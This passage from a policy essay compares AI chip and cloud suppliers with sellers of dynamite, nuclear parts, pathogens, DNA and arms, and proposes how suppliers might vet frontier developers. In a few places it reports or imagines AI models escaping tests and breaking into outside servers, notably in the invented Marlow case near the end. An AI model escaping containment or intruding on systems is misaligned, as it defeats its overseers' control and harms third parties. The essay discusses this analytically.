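His argument about bankruptcy is harder to answer. Suppose a developer with $500 billion in assets can release a model cautiously, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or more profitably, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it has, so it might as well take the larger profit. Under negligence, a jury might clear it if it had chosen the cautious release, which gives it a reason to be cautious.

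The same arithmetic is a reason to make suppliers liable too. If a cloud company with $3 trillion in assets were jointly liable, the two companies would together lose $1 trillion after the cautious release and $3.5 trillion after the less cautious one. The cloud company would then have a strong reason to insist on caution. It would also have a reason to drop small developers, however careful, because it would have to pay nearly all the damages they owed.

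### Dynamite dealers and makers of sound parts

American courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous items and refused to apply it to those who sell them, as Ramakrishnan reports. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a gun maker, the Oregon court required the danger to come from the activity itself and not from misuse. When blasting breaks a window, the blaster pays for it, not the firm that sold him good dynamite. If courts treated frontier training like blasting, the developer would be liable for the harm but its chip supplier would not.

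A second rule protects companies that make sound parts for other people's products. When a manufacturer builds a good valve into a badly designed machine, courts have been reluctant to make the valve company pay for the resulting injuries. Ramakrishnan cites *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), in which California's highest court doubted that a parts maker could insure against the unknowable hazards of every product that might contain its parts. He uses the rule to defend developers, whose models other companies build into products. It applies at least as naturally to chips, which work as their makers promise. A chip isn't strictly a part of the model, since it stays in the data centre, but its uses are at least as hard to foresee as those of an ordinary part.

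The reason for the rule is weaker when the buyer is a single frontier developer, because the supplier knows what its chips are for, whereas a valve maker with thousands of customers can't know what each of them builds. The rule also has an exception for a parts maker that plays a substantial role in integrating its part into the product, if that integration makes the product defective. Nvidia, whose engineers help developers speed up their software, is closer to that exception than a company that only ships hardware. But speeding up software doesn't make it defective, so the exception probably wouldn't apply without evidence that the engineers had helped to design something unsafe.

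American federal law requires dynamite dealers to have a licence and to sell only to buyers who have a licence or permit. The government has already vetted these buyers, so the dealer mostly has to check the paperwork. A chip supplier has no such permit to check when an American developer places an order.

Blasting is a poor guide to the scale of harm that frontier training could cause. Even a very bad quarry explosion kills only people nearby, and an insurer can pay the claims.

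### How nuclear suppliers avoid liability

Reactors bring the comparison closer because a bad accident can ruin a whole region. Many countries have special rules for paying the victims, based on *channelling of liability*, which makes the operator of a dangerous plant liable for accidents in place of its suppliers. Suppose a valve cracks in an Indian reactor and radioactive steam drifts over a town. Compensation then works in stages:

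1. The injured people claim from the operator, who must pay even if it did nothing wrong. They can't claim from the valve maker.
2. The operator pays up to a legal cap, using insurance or other funds that it had to arrange before it started the reactor.
3. If the claims exceed the cap, the government pays the excess, up to a second limit.
4. The operator may then try to recover its money from the valve maker, if it has a right of *recourse*.

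Victims benefit mainly because they don't have to work out which of several hundred companies made the faulty part. How much liability suppliers face depends on the last stage, where India was until recently much tougher on them than other countries were.

India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 gave the operator recourse if its contract with a supplier provided for it, if the supplier had delivered defective equipment or materials, or if someone had deliberately caused the accident (Toppo, 2025, *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*). Suppliers worried most about the defect ground because they couldn't negotiate it away. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, it left them with open-ended liability and was a key reason foreign reactor companies stayed out of India.

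The SHANTI Act, which replaced the 2010 law in December 2025, removed that ground and kept the other two. A supplier of faulty valves now pays only if it agreed to in its contract or meant to cause the accident. The Act also allows private Indian companies to run reactors, which only government bodies could do before. The government hopes to expand nuclear power from about 9 gigawatts to 100 by 2047.

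Parliament also changed the caps on operators' liability, which had been 15 billion rupees for any reactor above 10 megawatts. The cap is now 30 billion rupees (roughly $300 million) for the largest reactors, still 15 billion for mid-sized ones, and as low as 1 billion for smaller ones. The government covers damage above the operator's cap, up to an overall limit of 300 million International Monetary Fund special drawing rights (about $400 million), according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025). India can also draw on an international fund. The Japanese government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, hundreds of times that overall limit.

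Supporters of the change say India needs reactors and can't get enough of them while suppliers are afraid to sell. CSIS's *Back in Play* notes that American companies can now compete for the work, but that renewable energy with storage is still cheaper in most cases. Critics reply that suppliers will be less careful. Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, argues that the old clause encouraged safety because suppliers knew they might have to pay. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* also objects that victims can no longer take their claims to ordinary civil courts.

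Retired civil servants and scientists have challenged the Act in India's Supreme Court. Their lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, argued in August 2026 that an earlier judgment makes hazardous industries absolutely liable, with no upper limit. Chief Justice Surya Kant replied, in a remark and not a ruling, that a cap set by parliament wouldn't stop a constitutional court from awarding fair compensation (Roy, *Courts can override liability caps under SHANTI Act for nuclear accidents*). Kant also said at the hearing that parliament had passed the law to attract investment, and Bhushan answered that it allowed operators to cut corners (The Pioneer, *Nuclear liability cap*, 2026).

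The critics are right that a valve maker can prevent a faulty valve more easily than anyone else can, so freeing it from the cost of failure removes one of its reasons to be careful, but it has others. The operator can still insist on compensation in the contract. Under draft rules published in August, India would also license a foreign reactor design only if the regulator in its home country had approved it and a reactor of that design was already running somewhere (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026). Another draft rule would have experts review the caps every five years.

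### What frontier training lacks

Lawmakers protect nuclear suppliers as one part of a larger system, and most of the rest of that system doesn't exist for frontier training, so an AI supplier has a weaker case for the same treatment.

An Indian company needs a licence before it builds a reactor, and a separate safety authorisation from the nuclear regulator. *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the government had granted no private licences by late July 2026 because officials were still writing the rules. American developers trained several generations of frontier models before any state regulated them, and they still don't need a licence to start a training run.

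A nuclear reactor's operator is liable for harm without proof of fault. Negligence is the only claim clearly available to someone suing an AI developer, though some courts may also treat AI models as products, which would allow other claims. The state laws on frontier AI don't require developers to carry insurance for a catastrophe, and no government has promised to compensate the victims of one. The reporting and auditing duties in those laws are a limited version of nuclear oversight.

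AI suppliers, by contrast, are already protected in practice. A claim against them for aiding and abetting would fail, and courts don't hold sellers of dangerous goods or makers of sound parts liable. AI suppliers have roughly the protection nuclear suppliers have, but the public lacks the licensed operator, insurance and government money that make the nuclear arrangement tolerable. The Future of Life Institute's bill would add no-fault liability for developers and write the suppliers' protection into law. Its listed provisions don't include a licence or compulsory insurance.

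Reactors also differ from AI models in that engineers know how to make them safe. Weil notes that nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal or gas. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI model reliably do what its developer intends, particularly one much more capable than today's, and no legislature can remove this difference.

The Indian dispute was also about faulty equipment. A chip that helps to train a dangerous model has usually worked properly, so even a rule that punished suppliers for defects would rarely apply to its maker. The worry about AI suppliers is that they sell working equipment to someone who may accidentally do something terrible with it, which nuclear liability law barely addresses. Patel's comparison with enriched uranium doesn't help here either, because the fear in that case is that the buyer will build a bomb on purpose.

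### Risky experiments on viruses

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations public health officials should watch for in wild birds. But a virus that spreads between ferrets might also spread between people if it escaped, so the same experiments produced both the benefit and the risk, as frontier training does.

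American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government and accept inspections, and the FBI vets their staff. A laboratory may send a listed virus only to another registered laboratory, and only after officials approve the transfer. The supplier of the dangerous material has a legal duty to find out who is receiving it.

The rules for altering viruses depend more on who is paying. Under a 2024 White House policy, institutions had to identify risky experiments in federally funded research, and the funding agencies had to review the most dangerous ones in advance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or contagious, until officials had written a stricter policy. A government that pays for research can control it without passing a law, but it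 can't control frontier AI training this way because private investors pay for most of it.

### Companies that print DNA

Researchers can sometimes make a virus without starting from a sample. They send a genetic sequence to a company that manufactures DNA, and the company mails them the molecules. Over the past few decades, these companies have learned to make longer pieces, which a skilled biologist can assemble into a complete virus. Nearly all orders are for harmless work, such as developing tests and medicines. A DNA company is in much the same position as a chip supplier because its product has many good uses and a few that could kill millions of people.

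The US government first asked DNA companies to screen their orders in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. It revised its advice in 2023 and then made screening a condition of federal research funding, but the May 2025 executive order cancelled that requirement and left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

A replacement arrived on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains how it works. Scientists with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify who its customers are and compare every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a list of dangerous sequences. It must also report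 suspicious orders it can't resolve and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

The policy also covers desktop machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must block any job that an approved screening program hasn't cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use. Companies that sell AI chips outright, by contrast, have rarely had to supervise their products after the sale.

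A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against her whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It has large gaps. Privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises what experts told *Science* about other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that a terrorist could order many pieces shorter than 50 units from different companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that desktop machines already in use are exempt, and that biologists can make a pathogen more dangerous without buying synthetic DNA at all. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to carry it out.

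Many DNA companies want stricter rules than this. Screening costs money, so a company that does it can lose business to one that doesn't. That is why major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market, and Congress is considering two bipartisan bills. Chip suppliers that say someone else would sell anyway could also ask for a rule that binds every seller, so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones. Such rules could spread beyond the US. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

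The comparison fails because a chip supplier can't judge the risk from the order itself, as a DNA company can. An order for DNA is a list of letters, and a computer can recognise part of the smallpox virus in it, so the company can fill a customer's harmless order and refuse the dangerous one. An order for 100,000 chips doesn't show what the developer will train or how carefully it will test the result, so the supplier has to judge the customer. Esvelt's worry about split orders applies here too, because a developer can rent computing power from several cloud companies, none of which sees the whole project.

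### Which comparison fits best

The table gives each activity up to two points for each of three features it shares with frontier training: an aim other than harm, benefit and risk that come from the same act, and a worst case that reaches the whole world. The last two rows describe how governments treat each activity and its suppliers, mainly in the United States and, for nuclear power, India. These rows get no points because the comparison should help us decide how to treat frontier training and its suppliers.

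| | Blasting | Nuclear power | Pathogen research | Arms sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the customer's activity | Breaking rock (2) | Making electricity (2) | Understanding disease (2) | Injuring or threatening people, for good or bad ends (0) |
| Benefit and risk | Joint: one blast breaks rock and throws debris (2) | Joint: one reaction produces heat and radioactive material (2) | Joint: one experiment identifies a threat and creates it (2) | Separable: repelling an invader and shooting protesters are different acts (0) |
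| Worst case | Deaths near the site (0) | A ruined region (1) | A pandemic (2) | Usually a regional war (1) |
| **Resemblance to frontier training** | **4 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **6 of 6** | **1 of 6** |
| Oversight | Permits and strict liability | Licences, inspections, strict liability, compulsory insurance and state compensation | Registration for listed pathogens, and conditions on federal funding | Government approval of exports, and limits on use |
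| Burden on the supplier | Check the buyer's permit | Little beyond the contract | Verify customers, screen orders and report suspicious ones | Obtain an export licence |

Pathogen research gets full marks, but it still differs from frontier training. A pandemic would probably leave survivors, and the two industries have very different customers. The scores for arms sales are also debatable. Weil regards a gun's good and bad uses as inseparable, because nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. That is true of a gun's design, but a rifle exporter can still choose which governments to arm. If we adopted his view anyway, arms sales would score three, still the lowest in the table.

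How much a supplier must check its customer depends more on who else is checking that customer than on the size of the possible disaster. A reactor maker in India has less to check than an American dynamite dealer does, though a reactor can do vastly more damage. The Indian government examines a reactor operator before the operator can buy anything, so the reactor maker can rely on the licence. No government licenses every biology laboratory, so officials have turned to DNA companies to check their customers.

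Frontier developers are few, rich and well known, so a government could license them as easily as it licenses reactor operators. Until one does, their suppliers have to judge them for themselves, so a DNA company is a better model for these suppliers than a reactor maker. Even a licence wouldn't excuse a supplier that ignored what it knew about a customer. Direct Sales was convicted even though the customer whose orders it filled was a registered doctor.

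## What the supplier should check, and when the defence fails

A supplier that gets a large order from a frontier developer already knows what the chips are for, so it should ask how carefully the developer works. A DNA company can screen the order itself for danger, but a chip supplier has to examine the customer. It can then sell, sell on conditions, delay or refuse.

### Five questions for the developer

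Small orders and orders from film studios don't need this procedure. For a large sale to a known developer, the supplier can ask about five things:

| Question | Sell | Sell on conditions | Delay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework:** which test results would make the developer stop? | It has published specific results | Its framework is vague, but it agrees to fill the gaps by a set date | It has no framework yet | It has broken its own framework and defends doing so |
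| **Outside testing:** who else has tested its models? | Independent testers had enough time and access | Testers had limited access, which the contract widens | The tests aren't finished | It won't let outsiders test |
| **Incident record:** what has gone wrong, and who noticed? | It found its own incidents quickly and fixed the causes | It was slow to notice but has fixed the cause | It can't yet explain a serious incident | It hid a serious incident |
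| **Security:** could a thief steal the model, or the model escape from a test? | Outside experts found no serious gaps | It is repairing minor gaps | It has a serious gap | It won't repair a serious gap |
| **Readiness to stop:** who can halt a training run? | A named person can, and has practised it | A named person can, but has never practised it | Nobody has clear authority | It says it will carry on whatever the tests show |

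The supplier should act on the worst of the five answers instead of averaging them. For example, good security does little to reduce the risk if nobody at the company can halt a run that is going wrong.

A published framework is weak evidence by itself, because state laws already require large developers to have one. The supplier learns more by asking what the developer did the last time a test went badly. A developer that reports no incidents may not be looking for them, so one that reports several small incidents, each found by its own staff within hours, may well be the safer customer.

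Conditions work only while the supplier still has something to withhold, so a company that sells chips outright should deliver a big order in instalments and make each one depend on the developer's conduct since the last. It can also ask the developer to train a smaller model first.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

How much a supplier should do about a customer's conduct depends partly on its own role in the harm. The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish three roles:

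- A company *causes* a harm if its own activity brings the harm about. It should stop and make amends.
- A company *contributes* to a harm if it helps or encourages someone else to cause it. It should end its contribution, press the other company to change, and make amends for its share.
- A company is *directly linked* to a harm if it hasn't contributed but a business partner's harm is connected with its products or services. It should press the partner to change, but it doesn't have to make amends itself.

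In January 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, approved voluntary guidance that applies this distinction to AI. The guidance explicitly includes chipmakers, cloud providers and investors (OECD, 2026). An earlier update to the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies had already made clear that companies should look at their customers as well as their suppliers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*, this includes taking measures "prior to and at the point of sale".

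One of the OECD's examples shows when a supplier contributes to harm caused by its customer. Company X sells software that watches workers and flags signs of discontent. Company A, reportedly fined for illegal union-busting, buys it and uses it to pick out organisers for dismissal. Company X contributes to the harm because it designed a product that was likely to be harmful, left out safeguards and sold it to a customer with a bad record. If a university buys the same software to study productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff, Company X hasn't substantially helped, because it had no reason to expect this.

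A chip supplier is like Company X in only one of these respects. Its product isn't designed for surveillance or any other harm, so the case against it has to rest mainly on the customer's record. If the customer is a developer with a good record, the supplier would be at most directly linked to an accident. But the OECD warns that a company linked to harm can become a contributor if it keeps dealing with a harmful partner and does nothing about it. A supplier that ignored a serious incident and delivered the next 50,000 chips on schedule could therefore go from being directly linked to harm to contributing to it.

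The OECD treats ending a business relationship as a last resort. It prefers that a company stay and press for change where improvement is realistic, for example by writing safety expectations into contracts or making future orders depend on them. After a sale, the company can still withhold technical support and updates. But the OECD accepts that a harm may be severe enough to justify leaving. It measures severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be repaired, and human extinction would be the worst case on all three.

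The guidance is less helpful on which AI risks matter most. OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* criticises it for failing to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the Guiding Principles to organisations that buy and use AI systems, so it is more useful to a developer's customers than to its chip supplier.

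### Uses that a seller can foresee

A supplier might say that it never meant its chips to be used for harm. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, consider the same defence from developers of civilian AI that ends up in wars. They argue that people are responsible for *reasonably foreseeable* uses of their products, whether or not they intended or actually foresaw them. If someone, without your knowledge, builds a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, you aren't to blame for the death. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, refusing to think about where it will land doesn't excuse you.

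Trusilo and Danks think the responsibility for foreseeable uses can shrink or even disappear if the developer takes steps to prevent harm, and they propose three:

1. *Multi-perspective capability testing* compares how well non-experts do with the AI system against how well experts do. If students with the system can plan an attack as well as experienced officers, it has put a dangerous skill within many more people's reach.
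2. *Watermarks* are hidden marks in a model's internal numbers and in what it produces. Investigators who get hold of a misused model could trace it back to its developer. When Trusilo and Danks wrote, they knew of no such marks in models' internal numbers, though they saw no obvious technical barrier.
3. *Monitoring and reporting* means that developers watch for use in conflicts and pass what they learn to a government-led clearing house, which shares it with others.

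The testing proposal also needs a group of students working without the system, since otherwise nobody can tell how much the system helped the students who used it. Trusilo and Danks also overstate what the steps achieve. A developer that tests its model, finds that it helps students plan attacks, and sells it unchanged is more to blame than it was before the test, because it now knows the model can help attackers.

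They wrote about developers and armed conflict, but their standard also fits chip suppliers and accidents. A supplier can foresee frontier training with near certainty because the developer announces it, and the break-ins of July 2026 made accidents during testing foreseeable too. The supplier can adapt the three steps by asking to see capability test results, recording where each batch of chips goes, and requiring the developer to report incidents to it.

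### Four facts that bring the arms comparison back

Arms sellers supply Ukraine as well as governments that shoot protesters, so it isn't always shameful for a supplier to frontier AI to resemble an arms seller. But four facts would make the resemblance much closer.

**The developer is reckless.** A developer is reckless if it knows about a danger and goes ahead anyway, and only careless if it fails to notice the danger. Supplying a reckless developer is like selling tear gas to police who have already used it on peaceful crowds. The closest recent case is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's slowness to notice it is good evidence of carelessness, but to call OpenAI reckless, a supplier would need evidence that it knew its models might get out and still tested them without proper safeguards.

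A developer's response to an incident is therefore more revealing than the incident itself. Anthropic took its internal evaluations off the live internet after its own incidents. A developer that kept running the same tests in the same way after such incidents would have no excuse, and neither would a supplier that knew this and kept supplying it.

**The customer buys the computing power for military force.** Frontier developers already work for the US military. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon also wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked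 OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on allowing "all lawful purposes" and, when talks broke down, designated the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two sides were still in court in September. By then soldiers were using ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in Maven, a military software system.

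These contracts don't make every chip sale to OpenAI an arms sale. Each was worth less than a hundredth of the $30 billion that Nvidia alone put into OpenAI in 2026, so military work pays for only a small part of frontier training. But a supplier can't claim to be surprised by the military use, and a separate order for a data centre used to pick targets would effectively be an arms sale. The supplier would then have to ask, as an arms seller should, whom the armed force fights and how it treats civilians. Sometimes the sale would be justified, as arms sales to Ukraine are.

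**The supplier finances or helps design the project.** An ordinary seller gets paid whether or not the customer's project succeeds, but an investor profits only if it does, so the investor shares more of the customer's purpose. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's stakes in other companies grew from about $7 billion to $99 billion in the year to July 2026. Nearly $50 billion had gone into frontier developers. *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (webindia123, 2026) puts the total at $109.7 billion by late October.

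Nvidia has also guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' debts and commitments, including $105 billion for one data-centre project in Ohio that will house its equipment. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, quotes the analyst James Kisner as saying that a cynic might think Nvidia was "generating their own demand". He also warns that if AI spending fell, Nvidia would lose chip sales and its investments would lose value at the same time. A supplier with a large stake in a developer likewise has more to lose by refusing it chips, because it could lose both the sales and some of the value of its stake.

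Cloud providers have similar ties. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the developer reorganised in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Anthropic agreed to make Amazon its main training partner and help develop Amazon's later AI chips. These companies are much more involved than one that only sells hardware, but comparing them to an arms maker that lent a dictator the money for his rifles would be fair only if the developer was also doing wrong.

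Investors can also use their ownership well. The OECD suggests that they raise concerns with a company's managers, propose shareholder resolutions, vote against directors and, if nothing else works, sell their shares. An investor that uses its votes to demand outside testing has a better defence than one that asks only about returns.

**The supplier lobbies against oversight.** Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply with government policy. That is a respectable position for a company that leaves policy to the government, but much less so for one that campaigns to weaken that policy. An arms company can't cite its export licence as proof of good conduct if it persuaded the government to stop checking buyers.

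Nvidia campaigned against the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to countries such as China. But Nvidia only partly fits this description, because the bill was about who gets chips and Huang has supported outside auditors for developers. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, is a clearer case. It helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules. In late 2025 the group chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target.

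Companies are entitled to oppose bad laws, and some AI rules may be bad. But the comparison with arms sellers applies again when a supplier tries to stop others from checking its customers and also refuses to check them itself.

### Objections to checking

Suppliers don't have to be qualified to judge whether a model is safe, though many will say that they aren't. They can rely on people who are, just as a bank can lend to a builder without knowing how to design bridges. When a developer won't provide enough information, the OECD suggests using academic studies, reports by campaign groups and safety rating services.

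Large suppliers already examine their customers. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told analysts that before Nvidia helps to finance a customer's data centre, it looks "very deeply" at the company and its plans. A supplier able to judge whether a developer will repay a loan can also check whether anyone there has the authority to stop a training run.

The objection does show, however, that the five questions can help a supplier detect carelessness but not determine whether careful training is safe enough. If a supplier agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence built with present methods would be lethal, it would refuse to supply a training run that might produce one, even if the developer answered every question perfectly.

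Refusing a sale may also send the customer to a less careful seller. Anthropic, for example, held out for limits on how the military could use its models, and by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other companies' models. Holding out may have kept Anthropic out of work it thought wrong, but it didn't stop the military from using frontier AI.

Chips are harder to replace than access to a model. OpenAI can serve another customer by running more copies of a model it already has, while a rival chipmaker has to find spare factory capacity, and the developer may have to rewrite software for the new chips. A refusal could therefore delay a developer by months, even if another seller eventually supplied the chips. Still, the objection is a good reason to try setting conditions before refusing to sell, because a supplier that has stopped selling can no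 longer impose them. Suppliers could also agree on common conditions, as far as competition law allows.

Others object that private companies should not decide who may train frontier models. This worry is most serious when the supplier has few rivals or competes with its customer. Google, for example, could use a safety check as an excuse to hold back Anthropic. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would have a reason to treat them more leniently than their rivals.

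But the last two objections can't both fully apply to the same refusal. A supplier's refusal decides who may train only if the developer can't easily buy elsewhere, and in that case it does reduce the risk. And a company that invests nearly $50 billion in frontier developers already influences who can afford to train, whether or not it runs a safety check.

The supplier should limit its own discretion. It can publish its criteria, apply them to every developer, including those it partly owns, and let an outside reviewer hear complaints. It should refuse to sell to developers that are careless, not to those whose politics or products it dislikes. A public licensing system would be better, and a supplier that doesn't want the power to decide who can buy could tell legislators so.

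### One order from start to finish

Suppose Marlow, an invented developer, orders 100,000 chips to train its next model. In expectation, the order will save 100,000 lives, but it will also cause 82,000 deaths if Marlow is careful and 410,000 if it is careless. These figures, also invented, are a tenth of those in the earlier example, so the break-even point is the same. The supplier should sell only if the chance that Marlow is careless is below about 5.5 per cent.

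The supplier first checks the four facts. Marlow has no record of recklessness. It sells some services to its country's army, but these chips will go into an ordinary commercial data centre. The supplier isn't lobbying against oversight. Marlow asks the supplier to lend it a third of the price, but the supplier declines because, as a lender, it would lose money if it later had to stop deliveries.

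The supplier then asks the five questions. Marlow has a specific safety framework and good security, and a named manager has practised halting a run. The supplier still has to find out whether Marlow's testing and incident record are as good as Marlow says.

The supplier estimates, from experience with similar companies, that there is a 30 per cent chance Marlow is careless. Of 1,000 such developers, 700 would be careful and 300 careless. Suppose 90 per cent of careful developers would get a good report from outside testers, but so would 20 per cent of careless ones. Good reports would then go to 630 careful developers and 60 careless ones. Marlow gets a good report, so the chance that it is careless falls to 60 in 690, or 8.7 per cent.

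This is still too high, because the order would cause about 110,500 expected deaths and save 100,000 lives. The supplier therefore delays the order and hires a second team to go through Marlow's incident logs. Suppose 90 per cent of the remaining careful developers would pass this check, and 30 per cent of the remaining careless ones. That leaves 567 careful developers and 18 careless ones, so if Marlow passes, the chance that it is careless drops to 3.1 per cent and expected deaths fall to about 92,100.

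The supplier now attaches conditions to the sale and will deliver the chips in four instalments of 25,000. Marlow must report any serious incident within three days and give outside testers four weeks with each new model. The supplier may suspend deliveries if Marlow does neither.

But the verdict is wrong, because Marlow is one of the 18. It had prepared carefully for both checks but went back to rushing its tests once the first chips arrived. After the second instalment, a cloud company discovers that its servers have been broken into by one of Marlow's models, which Marlow hadn't noticed. The supplier then learns that the testers had four days with the model instead of four weeks.

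Suppose half of careless developers would show signs like these by this stage, but only 5 per cent of careful ones would. The chance that Marlow is careless then rises to 24 per cent. If the harm and benefit are spread evenly over the instalments, the remaining 50,000 chips would cause about 80,500 expected deaths and save 50,000 lives, so the supplier suspends the third delivery.

Other warning signs could have been Marlow loosening the limits in its safety framework just after a model exceeded them, or its safety staff starting to resign. The supplier should assign someone to watch for these signs, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the sale.

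Even after the supplier notices its mistake, Marlow keeps the 50,000 chips it already has. The supplier can only withhold support and warn the authorities, whereas a cloud provider could have cut Marlow off completely. Selling in instalments would also help only if carelessness caused visible small accidents before it caused a catastrophe.

The calculation could also have misled the supplier earlier, because it assumed that the two checks fail independently. If every careless developer that fooled the testers also fooled the people reading the logs, 60 careless developers would remain alongside the 567 careful ones. The chance that Marlow was careless would be 9.6 per cent, and the supplier shouldn't have sold at all. A second check is worth much more if it uses different evidence from the first, such as logs that the developer couldn't edit.

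The supplier can also delay or refuse a careful developer by mistake. Of the 700 careful developers, 133, or almost one in five, would fail at least one of the two checks. The supplier might discover its mistake if new testers found nothing wrong, or if the incident that worried it turned out to be someone else's fault. It should therefore tell a rejected developer what evidence would change its mind and set a date to review the decision.
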